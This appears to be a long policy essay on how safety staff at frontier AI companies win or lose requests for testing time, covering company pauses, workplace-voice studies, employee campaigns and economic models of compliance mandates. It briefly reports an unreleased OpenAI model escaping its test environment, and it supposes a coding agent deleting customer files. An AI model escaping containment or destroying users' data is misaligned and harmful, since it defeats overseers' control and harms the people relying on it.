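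OpenAI also faced other pressures. It announced the decision the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, and by then it had legal duties, including conditions set by the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Jain, however, cited only the company's own standard in explaining the decision.

Requests played a smaller part in OpenAI's earlier slowdown, in August. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. Senator Bernie Sanders was threatening action in the Senate at the time, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026). The pause was short. OpenAI told reporters that it began training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August, ten days after Heath's article.

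In September Altman told an all-staff meeting that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, noted that the company was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. The shortage gave OpenAI a reason besides safety to favor a pause, and outsiders can't easily tell how much each reason mattered.

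### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced the largest set of concessions to safety so far. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model's weights (the files thieves would need to copy it) and improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as people intend). Anthropic may extend the delay if it hasn't made enough progress by January.

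Anthropic had also transferred dozens of technical staff from teams that build and run models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones.

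This case includes most of what safety advocates at other companies asked for and didn't get. Managers reassigned people from core development to safety, and the schedule was delayed. The transfers may matter more than the delay, because Amodei said the first people transferred would stay in their new roles indefinitely.

How much difference the delay makes is a separate question. In Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated the effect of each measure.

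| Measure | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|
| Starting one pretraining run six weeks late | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
| Waiting 14 days before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks before AI can fully automate AI research, and about 4 weeks before it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| Waiting 60 to 90 days, as Amodei proposes for a future law | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, for the same two milestones |

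The six-week figure is so small because research continues while the training run waits. Staff can keep testing ideas and apply what they learn to the January run, which may make it better than a November run would have been. The estimates for the waiting periods assume that a developer applies these periods to every new model throughout the coming period of rapid progress.

All these figures come from a model of AI progress with wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks the 2 to 3 days are a slight underestimate. Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project after leaving OpenAI, and the group wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, so it is not a neutral judge, though it did praise parts of Amodei's plan. Its forecast also measures only how much later dangerous systems arrive. Six weeks of security work could be worth much more than a three-day delay if it stops someone from stealing the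 weights.

Some readers doubted that the delay was real. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the key passage on the forum LessWrong as *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, and one commenter asked whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of pretraining and would have used its chips for later training stages anyway. Another commenter pointed out that Anthropic was making other sacrifices too, such as moving many researchers to safety work. Outsiders would need Anthropic's earlier training schedule to tell whether the pause changed its plans for the chips.

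### Why Anthropic slowed down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called Anthropic's steps voluntary and unilateral, and said no incident had caused the delay. He still thought a complete halt to AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, but he had become convinced that developers needed to slow down enough to get through the most dangerous period. Amodei has worked on AI risks since at least 2016, so he may well have wanted to take these steps for some time.

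He also had plenty of encouragement. Hubinger and Marks had made their views public, and several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months. On the day Anthropic went public, 11 days before the announcement, Coxon spoke to more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

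Timing can't show which of these influences led to a decision, because in the second half of 2026 almost any decision would have come soon after a resignation, a protest or an escaped model. A better test would be a company that faced the same pressure under a less worried chief executive. OpenAI comes closest. According to Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, Altman and Brockman wrote on the same day that OpenAI had taken a similar step with its next flagship model. This suggests shared pressure had some effect whatever the chief executive believed. But OpenAI had also had its own safety failures, and a leading company gives up less by slowing down once its rival has done so.

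Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading in a newly listed company is poor evidence that investors like safety work, especially when there were also rumours of a breakthrough in breaking encryption. Still, the rise makes it harder for executives at other companies to argue to staff that shareholders would never accept a delay.

A legal duty is least likely to explain Anthropic's steps, since Amodei was asking for laws that would make developers assess risks before training, admit outside evaluators and observe a waiting period. A company that has already taken such steps has an interest in seeing its competitors made to follow. Because the steps are voluntary, Anthropic can also reverse them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, observes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage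 and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways that are not obvious to outsiders.

### Google DeepMind

For years, Google DeepMind's leaders asked Google, which bought the company in 2014, for a more independent legal structure, partly because they did not think a single corporation should control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks without agreeing. Even founders and senior managers, who were far better placed than any safety engineer to win such a change, needed the parent company's consent.

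Less senior staff have fared no better, as far as is publicly known. In May 2024, nearly 200 Google DeepMind employees signed a letter asking the company to end its contracts with military organisations. Four employees said leadership had given no meaningful response, TIME reported that August. The letter was about military contracts rather than pre-launch testing, so it is weak evidence of how the company would treat an engineer who wanted two more weeks to test a model.

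### Quiet refusals and quiet approvals

Most of these cases became public because someone resigned or a company announced something. Suppose staff at one developer make 100 requests for safety resources in a year. Leaders grant 60 and refuse 40, and two of the people they refuse resign in public. Outsiders hear of two refusals and no approvals. They would hear the same if leaders had granted 98 requests and refused only those two. Outsiders can therefore infer almost nothing about how often a company agrees from the number of public resignations.

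Unreported approvals of safety staff's requests are probably common, and unreported refusals may be just as common. A manager who gives a team three more days and some spare chips has no reason to tell a reporter, and neither does the team. An employee who is refused can move to another project or decide not to ask again, and employees who hold shares in a company about to go public have a lot to lose by complaining.

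People who resign publicly are also not typical employees. Widder and colleagues found that engineers with savings could refuse work more easily, so we are likely to hear more from long-serving employees who have already made their money than from recent hires on work visas. Some online readers of Robinson's essay raised the issue of money as a jibe, saying that anyone who leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience should disclose how many shares they hold and have sold.

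Not every departure follows a lost argument. *OpenAI 2024-2025* reports that at least seven OpenAI researchers left for Meta's superintelligence lab in the summer of 2025. It seems unlikely that they left because they thought OpenAI was moving too fast.

Companies also choose what to announce. They may write about a six-week delay, but a decision to skip a round of testing becomes public only if an employee reports it. OpenAI dominates the record partly because many of its former staff have talked to the press. Google DeepMind's shorter record doesn't show that its safety staff get more of what they ask for.

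Someone with access to a company's internal messages could count safety staff's requests and record what happened to each. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly an employee's access, who could ask for such a count. The count would be most useful if it included requests that staff dropped before anyone had to refuse them.

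## Which ways of pressing from inside succeed?

Outsiders can't count how often safety staff at frontier developers get what they ask for, but researchers have studied how employees in other workplaces persuade managers to act. A safety engineer could use most of the same methods, such as choosing which argument to make, telling a manager that a plan is wrong, adding safety questions to an existing review, filing a formal report, or making a demand with colleagues. Much of the evidence comes from restaurants, business students and ordinary listed firms, and little of it from companies that train frontier models.

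### Moral arguments and business arguments

Employees who want their company to do some good often assume that they should talk about money. In *The money or the morals?*, Mayer, Ashford and colleagues (2019) ran four studies to test that assumption on requests about social issues, such as protecting the environment or reducing poverty. They counted a request as successful if the manager put time, money or attention into the issue, which is also what a safety engineer wants.

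| Who took part | What they did | Which argument did best |
|---|---|---|
| 141 working adults | Recalled raising a social issue with management | A moral one that fitted the company's mission and values |
| 88 pairs of employees and managers | The employee described the argument, and the manager rated how persuasive it was and how the company responded | A moral one that fitted the mission |
| 170 adults | Imagined supervising staff at a manufacturer and read arguments for a green technology | A business one |
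| 305 pairs of employees and managers | The employee described the argument, and the manager reported the time and money spent on the issue | A moral one that fitted the company's values |

In the three surveys, moral language worked best when the employee linked it to something the company already said it stood for. Mayer thought that without that link it could backfire by reminding the manager how little the issue had to do with the company's main business. Managers seemed to act because they expected to feel guilty if they refused, and the researchers did not find that the moral argument worked by inspiring them.

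The experiment with the green technology had the opposite result. In the American Psychological Association's release *Advocating for social issues at work more likely to succeed linking morality* (2019), Mayer says people in an imaginary situation may have answered as they thought a manager should. That may be right, but the experiment was also the only one of the four studies in which the researchers chose the argument. In the surveys the employees chose it, and someone who knows that the boss cares about the environment is more likely to make a moral case and more likely to succeed with any case. Also, only about half of the 141 people in the first survey had ever raised a social issue with management, so the relevant sample is smaller than it looks.

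The effect may also be modest. In slides on the early results, Mayer (2016) reported no effect for the business case and plotted results for the moral case on a chart whose axis runs from 5 to 6, so the best and worst approaches shown differed by at most one point on the rating scale.

An engineer at OpenAI or Anthropic can easily link a safety request to the company's mission, since both companies say they exist to make advanced AI go well. But a colleague who wants to launch on time can appeal to the same mission. The fear of less responsible competitors that Samuel Marks described at Anthropic is also a moral argument for launching.

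### Telling a manager that the plan is wrong

The engineer who asks for two more weeks is objecting to someone's launch date, whatever argument they use. In *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up*, Burris (2012) compared how managers react to employees who try to change an accepted policy or practice ("challenging voice") and to employees who defend one ("supportive voice").

*Upward Communication*, from the Institute for Public Relations, summarises Burris's three studies. In the first, he collected data from 281 store managers and their supervisors at 281 restaurants. Employees who challenged current practice more often received poor performance ratings, while those who supported it received better ones. In the second, 45 business students and working professionals played the part of a manager and read about an employee who either challenged or supported current practice. They rated the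 challenger as less loyal, more threatening and worse at the job, and were less likely to accept the challenger's ideas. In the third, 51 teams of four undergraduates planned supplies for a small chain of bookshops. Challengers again received lower ratings and less support for their suggestions.

The challengers in the restaurant data may really have been worse at their jobs. The experiments make this less likely, although 45 people playing the role of managers is a small sample. Unlike a restaurant, a frontier developer pays some of its staff to find faults. Managers may not see a tester who reports a dangerous result as disloyal, since reporting it is the tester's job, but they may if the tester asks to postpone the launch because of it.

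Being on good terms with the boss may not help. Hurst, one of the researchers on a University of Notre Dame study, said that employees did not raise risks and objections more readily with leaders they felt close to, and that those leaders were not more receptive. The researchers had expected both. North Carolina State University describes two later studies of why leaders hesitate to empower employees who challenge them, even though such employees tend to be good for the business.

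The listener's ability to act probably matters more. In two field studies, Burris et al. (2022) found that the benefits of speaking up depended on the listener's rank and competence. Competent managers helped turn an idea into action because they had resources. The engineer's own manager has few resources to offer, so even a sympathetic conversation may achieve little. The engineer would do better to persuade a research lead, who has chips to lend.

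If the company has published a safety framework that calls for thorough testing, the engineer could also try to make the request sound less like a challenge by presenting the extra two weeks as a way of following the framework. The product lead would then seem to be the one departing from policy. Burris didn't test this tactic, but it fits his finding that managers prefer people who defend existing rules, and Mayer's finding about values the company already claims to hold.

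### Adding questions to an existing review

Some advocates avoid the argument by adding their questions to a process that product teams already have to complete. Deng, Yildirim and colleagues call this "piggybacking" in *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness* (2023). They interviewed 17 practitioners and then held five workshops. In all, 23 people from 17 companies took part, including data scientists, designers and product managers.

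One data scientist had written checklists to help product teams spot racial bias, but the company had repeatedly refused to adopt them. The company took privacy very seriously, and every product team had to fill in the privacy team's ten-question assessment before launching anything. A colleague suggested adding fairness questions to that form, and the privacy team became an ally. The data scientist no longer had to persuade anyone to fill in a checklist. People from other teams then got in touch to say they wanted to work on fairness too.

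Others made use of engineers' respect for numbers. One product manager, who said engineers "just don't like low scores," began scoring models from 1 to 10 and gave a low score to any feature without a fairness analysis.

Practitioners also did a lot of "bridging", helping colleagues in different jobs understand a problem in the same way. They ran hackathons and workshops, and wrote glossaries that explained fairness measures through examples from their own products. At a small start-up, one engineer wrote a crash course on fairness in her spare time, and the company later gave it to every new employee. Bridging can make other methods easier, because a data scientist and a designer who mean different things by "fair" are unlikely to ask for the same test. But it takes many hours, which managers usually overlooked, and colleagues did not always see why it had to continue. When one designer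 scheduled another fairness workshop, a colleague asked whether the previous one had already given them the answer.

Piggybacking on mandatory privacy procedures is the most promising of these tactics for someone with no authority. Teams must complete a form before launch, so adding questions to it gives advocates something close to the power to delay, although a team can answer a question badly and still launch. The advocates added their questions without asking a senior leader to give anything up. The evidence is limited, because only four participants described using the tactic and the researchers did not measure whether it changed any product.

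The people who used these tactics also had doubts about them. The data scientist thought the arrangement with the privacy team might not last and wanted leaders to provide proper resources. Product managers who relied on scores knew they were a poor measure of harm to real people.

Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, found much the same limits when they interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at American technology companies. The interviewees made progress when they could present a problem as a matter of product quality or regulatory compliance, but had much more trouble with other problems. A safety engineer might therefore get a test for unreliable answers onto the launch form quite easily, because customers complain about them. A test for whether the model would help someone make a pathogen is harder to justify on grounds of product quality.

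### Filing a report

Many companies also have a hotline or website where employees can report misconduct to management, often anonymously. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million such reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. A firm that sells reporting systems supplied the data. Companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits.

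In *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), the two researchers gave figures from an earlier version that covered more than 900 companies. They compared companies whose use of the system differed by one standard deviation, a measure of companies' typical distance from the average.

| Period | Pending lawsuits | Total settlements |
|---|---|---|
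| The following year | 3.9% fewer | 8.9% lower |
| The following three years | 6.9% fewer | 20.4% lower |

These figures suggest that if a company with average use paid $10 million in settlements over three years, a similar company with use one standard deviation higher would pay about $8 million.

Stubben and Welch think internal reports help prevent lawsuits, because managers who hear about a problem early can deal with it. But the companies that used their reporting systems most were also older and more profitable, and in a subsample of large firms, those with weak corporate governance were less likely to be active users. A well-run company may encourage its staff to report problems and also give people fewer reasons to sue, so it could have more reports and fewer lawsuits even if the reports had no effect.

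The comparison could also understate the benefit of reporting, because a company with a lot of misconduct should get both more reports and more lawsuits. The researchers can't fully separate these effects, so the true benefit could be larger or smaller than the table suggests.

The findings make it risky for a board to treat a low number of reports as good news. In an article for NAVEX, a company that sells reporting systems, Stubben and Welch say that many leadership teams told them their goal was to have no reports. A company can reach that goal by not telling employees that the system exists.

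The main limitation for safety work is that people usually use these systems to report broken rules, in areas such as accounting, harassment, theft and workplace safety. An engineer at an AI company could report a product lead for skipping a test that the safety framework requires in much the same way. But an engineer who distrusts a passing score and wants two more weeks of testing has no misconduct to report.

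### Project Maven

Employees have won larger concessions by acting together. The best-known case began when Google signed a $9 million contract with the US Department of Defense to build software that would interpret drone images. The work was part of Project Maven, and many people saw it as a trial run for a $10 billion cloud computing contract.

News of the contract came out in March 2018. About 4,000 employees signed a petition asking Google to cancel it and to promise never to build technology for war. Executives held a discussion with some of the employees who wrote the petition, which the rest of the staff could watch, but it reassured few people.

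*Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) recounts how a group of influential engineers at Google refused to build an "air gap", a physical separation between machines that hold government data and all the company's other machines. Colleagues called the engineers the Group of Nine. Google needed the air gap to compete for secure government contracts, and without it would have been at a serious disadvantage against Amazon and Microsoft. But Google did not want to alienate the engineers or go around them.

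In June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew the Maven contract. A week later it published AI principles, including a pledge not to pursue AI for weapons. In October it dropped out of the bidding for the $10 billion contract.

We can't tell how much the petition, the press coverage and the refusal each contributed, because they all happened within about three months. The refusal probably mattered much more than the group's size would suggest, because Google could ignore a signature but needed an air gap to bid for secure work.

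### Why some campaigns win

Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, attributes successes like this one mainly to the scarcity of AI researchers' skills, which made the researchers hard to replace. They also shared a culture that made it easier to act together. Companies that sell to the public, as Google does, also have to worry more about their reputation than those with a few large clients. But few technology workers belonged to unions, and many had signed non-disclosure agreements. Belfield cites a small British survey in which 16% of people working in AI said they had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers.

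Boag and colleagues objected that Belfield relied on a handful of famous cases and did not convincingly explain why some campaigns fail. They coded 150 collective actions over ethical issues from an archive of news reports. Of these, 73 were letters or petitions, 13 were assemblies, 11 were protest strikes and 9 were attempts to build alternative institutions such as unions. The archive misses campaigns that never reached the press, and the researchers did not calculate what share of the 150 succeeded. They chose the campaigns they describe at length because those campaigns had succeeded.

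Their most useful idea comes from the labour organiser Jane McAlevey, who wrote that "high concession costs require high power", meaning that workers need more power to win demands that would cost their employer more. After the 2016 election, 2,843 technology workers pledged not to help build a registry of Muslims in the United States, and Google, Microsoft, Apple and others soon made similar commitments. That promise cost the companies little because they had no such contract to lose. In 2018, 500 Amazon employees asked their company to give up an existing business, selling face recognition to the police. Amazon suspended those sales only in June 2020, after tens of millions of people had protested against police violence and a day after IBM said it would leave the market.

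A request for two more weeks of testing lies somewhere between these cases. The company would lose much less by agreeing to it than by giving up a line of business, but it would lose something immediately, unlike with the promise about the registry.

### What became of the weapons pledge

In August 2018, two months after the Maven decision, Google employees learned of another project they objected to, a censored search engine for China. Two of them wrote in an email that having to organise against each new project was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". They had noticed the main weakness of the Maven victory, which was that Google had given up a contract and made a promise without giving employees the power to decide on later contracts or on the promise itself.

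Google removed the weapons pledge from its AI principles in February 2025 and signed an AI deal with the Pentagon the following year. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, an essay from July 2026, Alex Turner describes trying to stop the deal. He spoke to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and tried to give Google stronger reasons not to sign. In his own time he wrote limits and oversight rules for government AI contracts, and had experts in military and surveillance law review them. Senior managers insisted that Google would not give in. By Turner's account, nobody evaluated his proposal and Google quietly signed the deal. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, then insisted that the company's AI principles "haven't changed".

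This is one side's account, but in it even a sympathetic and very senior listener wasn't enough. Dean had signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned from Google DeepMind that October over its current military contracts. The BBC spoke to several others who had recently left, according to *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (Slashdot, 2026).

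Several things may explain why employees won in 2018 and lost in 2026. Turner describes the Pentagon as trying to intimidate Anthropic, so Google may have had more to fear from refusing in 2026. A researcher who argues against a deal also has less to withhold than engineers whose work the company needs to carry it out. Hassabis said in 2019 that individual researchers "have a lot of power" because they were scarce.

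### Campaigns at OpenAI and across the industry

OpenAI's staff were more successful in the autumn of 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, had been expected to give a second $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American political fund that can raise unlimited sums). *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reported that he told staff he had no plans to do so and called the matter "so much of a distraction". *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) used internal messages to show the politics behind the decision and credited the employees.

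The employees seem to have had real influence, but cancelling the donation was an easy concession because it didn't take computer chips from a research team or delay a product. It also ended a quarrel between Brockman and people OpenAI badly needs.

*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes elite researchers challenging executives at several companies. The newsletter version, *AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, 2026), suggests that any deal the companies make with the government or with each other will also have to satisfy their top scientists. *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that some of these researchers have pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars and considerable freedom to speak in public. This is an extreme case of Belfield's scarcity argument. An employee with that much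 money can afford to resign, and the company knows that a rival would hire them at once.

Few technology workers are in that position. *The Future of Tech Labor* (2025) draws on interviews with 44 American worker-organisers, including engineers, customer support specialists, quality testers and gig workers. They described fragmented and unstable jobs that made organising harder. A contractor who tests a chatbot for harmful answers may know as much about a particular danger as a famous scientist, but the company can replace the contractor within a week.

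Some employees now press the government instead of their own company. The July 2026 letter about slowing the automation of AI development was a petition to the US government (Washenko, 2026, *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*). Vice-presidents at Meta and Google supported it, according to WFTV's *Tech industry workers urge U.S. government to slow pace of A.I. development* (2026). Vice-presidents can approve a good deal inside their companies, so their support suggests they didn't think their companies could solve the problem alone.

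### Conditions that recur

Nearly every success involved allies, and the most useful ones controlled something. The privacy team had a form that was required for every launch, and the Group of Nine controlled a piece of engineering. McAlevey warns that many campaigners talk only to people who already agree with them. She suggests finding the colleagues others trust by asking people who they go to when they don't know how to do a task. A safety engineer who asks this may well be pointed to someone in infrastructure or product who has never attended a meeting about AI risk.

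An executive sponsor helps if they have the resources and are willing to use them. Dean's sympathy did not stop the Pentagon deal, and Burris's later work also suggests that an advocate needs a listener who can act.

Scarcity of skills is the condition that applies most directly to frontier developers, but it may not last. Belfield expected universities to train many more specialists and was unsure whether demand would keep up. Companies now use AI agents for a growing share of research. If these agents can do most of what a researcher with scarce skills does, a threat to resign will worry executives less.

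Outside attention helped at Google in 2018 and at Amazon in 2020, but employees can rarely generate it when they need it. It also fades, and by the time Google dropped its weapons pledge, nearly seven years after the protest, the press had long since turned to other stories.

The most relevant evidence is the least precise. Mayer, Burris, and Stubben and Welch offer samples and comparisons, but they studied social causes, restaurant staff and complaints about misconduct. The research on AI practitioners and technology campaigns comes from workplaces much more like AI companies, but it consists mostly of interviews and news reports. To find out which method works best at a frontier developer, researchers would need a company that would let them compare, for example, launches where the review form includes a question about unfinished safety tests with launches where it doesn't.

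## Why would a legal duty change what executives and engineers choose?

When an engineer asks for two more weeks of testing, the product lead can usually refuse and launch anyway without facing consequences. A compliance mandate is meant to make that refusal hurt the company's finances or an individual officer's career. It can also ease the fear that a rival will launch first, create a written record of the refusal, and make it safer for the engineer to ask. Each of these effects depends on conditions that often aren't met.

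### What a fine has to outweigh

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974) treats lawbreaking as an economic choice in which people compare the gain from an offence with the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it. Applying this to a company assumes that the decision-maker roughly knows both numbers and cares about the company's money.

Suppose a developer earns $20 billion a year, or about $769 million every two weeks, and delays a new model by two weeks to finish the tests. Most customers would keep paying for the older model, so suppose the delay costs the developer a tenth of that two-week revenue, about $77 million.

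A $1 million fine for skipping the tests can't change this decision, because the company would still come out $76 million ahead if the regulator caught every case. A fine of 3% of annual revenue would be $600 million. The company would then do better to wait if the chance of being fined were above about 13% ($77 million divided by $600 million).

Before a company is fined for skipping the tests, somebody has to discover that it skipped them, and the regulator has to decide to act and then win. If the chance of discovery is 30%, and 40% of discovered cases end in a fine, the overall chance of a fine is 12%, which is too low to stop the company from launching. If employees know how to report a skipped test and the chance of discovery rises to 50%, the overall chance rises to 20%, and the same fine is enough to make the company wait.

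Waiting may also cost much more than $77 million. In a passage that StanislavKrym quoted, Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If customers moved to a rival and the imaginary developer lost all its revenue for the two weeks, waiting would cost more than a $600 million fine, even if the fine were certain.

The incentive also depends on what the law punishes. Suppose it punishes only actual harm, and one skipped test in a hundred leads to harm that can be traced to the company. The expected fine for skipping a test is then $6 million, far below the cost of waiting. A duty to run the tests lets the regulator act on every skipped test, including the 99 that don't lead to traceable harm. This is especially important for the worst harms, because a company can't pay more than it owns.

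### Reputation and access to a market

A penalty can cost a company more than the fine. Customers may leave, and a regulator may have the power to keep a product off the market. The table adds invented figures for both losses to the example. The company loses $400 million from departing customers and $1.25 billion from a three-month ban in a market that provides a quarter of its revenue.

| What a penalty brings | Total loss | Waiting pays if the chance of a penalty exceeds |
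|---|---|---|
| $1 million fine | $1 million | No chance is high enough |
| 3% fine | $600 million | 13% |
| 3% fine and lost customers | $1 billion | 8% |
| $1 million fine and a ban | $1.25 billion | 6% |
| 3% fine, lost customers and a ban | $2.25 billion | 3% |

A trivial fine combined with a ban deters a company more than a large fine alone, as long as the company believes the regulator would actually ban a product that many people use.

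How much reputational damage adds to a penalty seems to depend on who was harmed. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2015), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, examined 40 cases between 2001 and early 2011 in which the British financial regulator or the London Stock Exchange penalised a listed company. Neither body normally made a case public until it was finished, so investors learned of the misconduct and the penalty together. The companies' shares fell by an average of 1.68% over three days. Fines and compensation accounted for 0.27 percentage points, and the researchers attributed the other 1.41 to reputation. The reputational loss was therefore about nine times the average fine, or about five times the fine and compensation combined.

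The loss appeared only in the 26 cases in which the company had wronged its own customers or investors. In the other 14, the company had harmed outsiders, for example by failing to guard against money laundering, and its shares did not fall measurably. Fourteen is a small sample, but earlier studies, most of them American, had found the same pattern. In a column for VoxEU, the researchers concluded that penalties should be much greater when the victims are outsiders.

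An AI developer's concern for its reputation would therefore protect its customers better than other people. Customers will remember if the developer skips a test and its coding agent then deletes their files. But if it skips a test of whether the model helps people make biological weapons, those at risk are mostly not its customers, and the 8% in the table goes back up to 13%. An attack would surely damage the developer's reputation, but a regulator that penalises a skipped test is trying to act before an attack happens.

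### The officer who signs

The person who makes a company's decision can have different financial incentives from the company. Suppose the chief executive owns 0.5% of the imaginary developer. Through those shares, waiting costs the executive about $385,000, and the $600 million fine would cost $3 million. Both figures are 0.5% of the company's, so the executive should prefer to wait when the chance of a penalty is above the same 13%. A $1 million bonus for launching on time would make an on-schedule launch worth nearly $1.4 million to the executive and raise that threshold to 46%.

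A law that makes the executive personally responsible can reverse this. If a penalty would also cost them $10 million in lost pay and future jobs, they stand to lose $13 million in all, and the threshold falls to about 11%. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) treats the choice between a fine and a prison term as one of the basic questions of enforcement. The difference is large for an executive, because an employer can quietly compensate them for a fine but can't serve a prison sentence for them.

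All this assumes that the named officer has the authority to decide. If the law names a compliance officer who can only advise, the company has someone to blame, but the executive who wants to launch still has a threshold of 46%. Officers may also prefer not to know about a problem, since they are harder to punish if nobody warned them. A law can counter that by making them responsible for finding out. An officer who fears ruin may then hold up harmless releases.

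### Two developers and one launch date

*Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) studies choices whose value depends on what others choose. It opens with a story from hockey. After a stick badly injured Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins, another player told Newsweek that it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but that he didn't because the other players didn't. He said that if the league made them wear helmets, they all would, "and nobody would mind".

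AI executives can sound a lot like the hockey players. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei, several other Anthropic founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the July 2026 statement asking the US government for tools to slow AI development. They already have more power than almost anyone to slow their own companies down.

A simple game shows why developers might want a law anyway. Two developers are about to launch competing models, and each can test for two weeks or launch now. The table gives one developer's result in millions of dollars, relative to what it would get if both launched now. The other developer faces the same choice.

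| | Rival tests | Rival launches now |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer tests** | +50 | −77 |
| **Developer launches now** | +30 | 0 |

If both developers test, both gain, because neither loses customers to the other and they are less likely to have an accident that frightens people away from the whole industry. If only one tests, it loses $77 million and some of its customers go to the other. A developer will therefore test if it expects its rival to test, since 50 is more than 30, but will launch without testing if it expects its rival to do the same. Both can end up launching and gaining nothing, even though both would prefer that they had both tested.

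With these numbers, a developer should test only if it is at least 79% sure that its rival will test too. A voluntary commitment may not inspire that much confidence. For example, another Bruins player, Don Awrey, said he would start wearing a helmet no matter what anybody thought, but Schelling noted that television viewers in Boston knew he hadn't. A mandate can give developers that confidence if each believes the regulator will enforce it against the other. The regulator may then rarely have to punish anyone, because a developer that trusts its rival to comply has no reason to cheat.

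Now suppose that launching while the rival tests brings in $90 million instead of $30 million, because customers switch quickly and stay. Each developer now does better to launch whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both tested. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both developers would still welcome a law that bound them both, but each would break it if it expected to get away with it, so an executive who sincerely asks for regulation may still need monitoring. The law deters a developer whose rival complies only if the expected penalty exceeds $40 million, the difference between the $90 million from launching alone and the $50 million each earns if both test. With a $600 million fine, the chance of being fined has to be about 7%. If a developer thinks its rival will break the law regardless, that chance has to be 13% again.

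Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, analyse a much richer game in which two profit-seeking firms keep adjusting their speed while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They race if the risk is low, but self-interest can hold them both back if it is high enough to make racing unprofitable. In between, they may race or slow down, depending on what each expects of the other. A law probably needs the least force in that middle range, where firms mainly lack a reason to trust each other. Fudenberg and Koh also find that firms have more trouble slowing down together when they can temporarily hide new capabilities from each other. A duty to disclose what internal models can do might therefore help even if it required no particular test.

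Rivalry is only one source of the pressure to race, though. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides that pressure into impatience, the danger a firm imposes on others, and the contest itself. Duties that apply equally to all developers mainly address the contest. A developer without rivals could still take risks with other people's lives, and extending its duties to competitors would not change that.

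People playing such a game seem to respond to each other's choices. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, found that their 338 participants chose unsafe development more often after an opponent had done so. This finding came from an exploratory analysis after the planned hypotheses had failed.

A domestic law also can't impose equal duties on labs abroad. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the Trump administration's objection to a pause: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." This is a better argument against a long pause than against two weeks of testing. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and two weeks would use up less than a tenth of a six-month lead. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many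 years of slowdown, which would probably require an agreement with China that no domestic mandate can provide.

The same duty can take very different shares of competitors' revenue. A compliance function that costs $10 million a year takes 0.05% of the imaginary developer's revenue, but 10% of the revenue of a start-up that earns $100 million. When Amodei called for mandatory testing in June 2026, Axios predicted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. An executive might support a law to escape the game in the table or to burden smaller rivals, and outsiders would see the same support either way.

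### Refusals on paper

Many refusals of safety requests are never written down. A product lead might tell an engineer in a corridor that more testing can wait until after the launch, and a year later nobody can show that the engineer asked. If the law requires the company to record who asked for more testing, who refused and why, the refusal can come up later in a regulator's investigation or a lawsuit.

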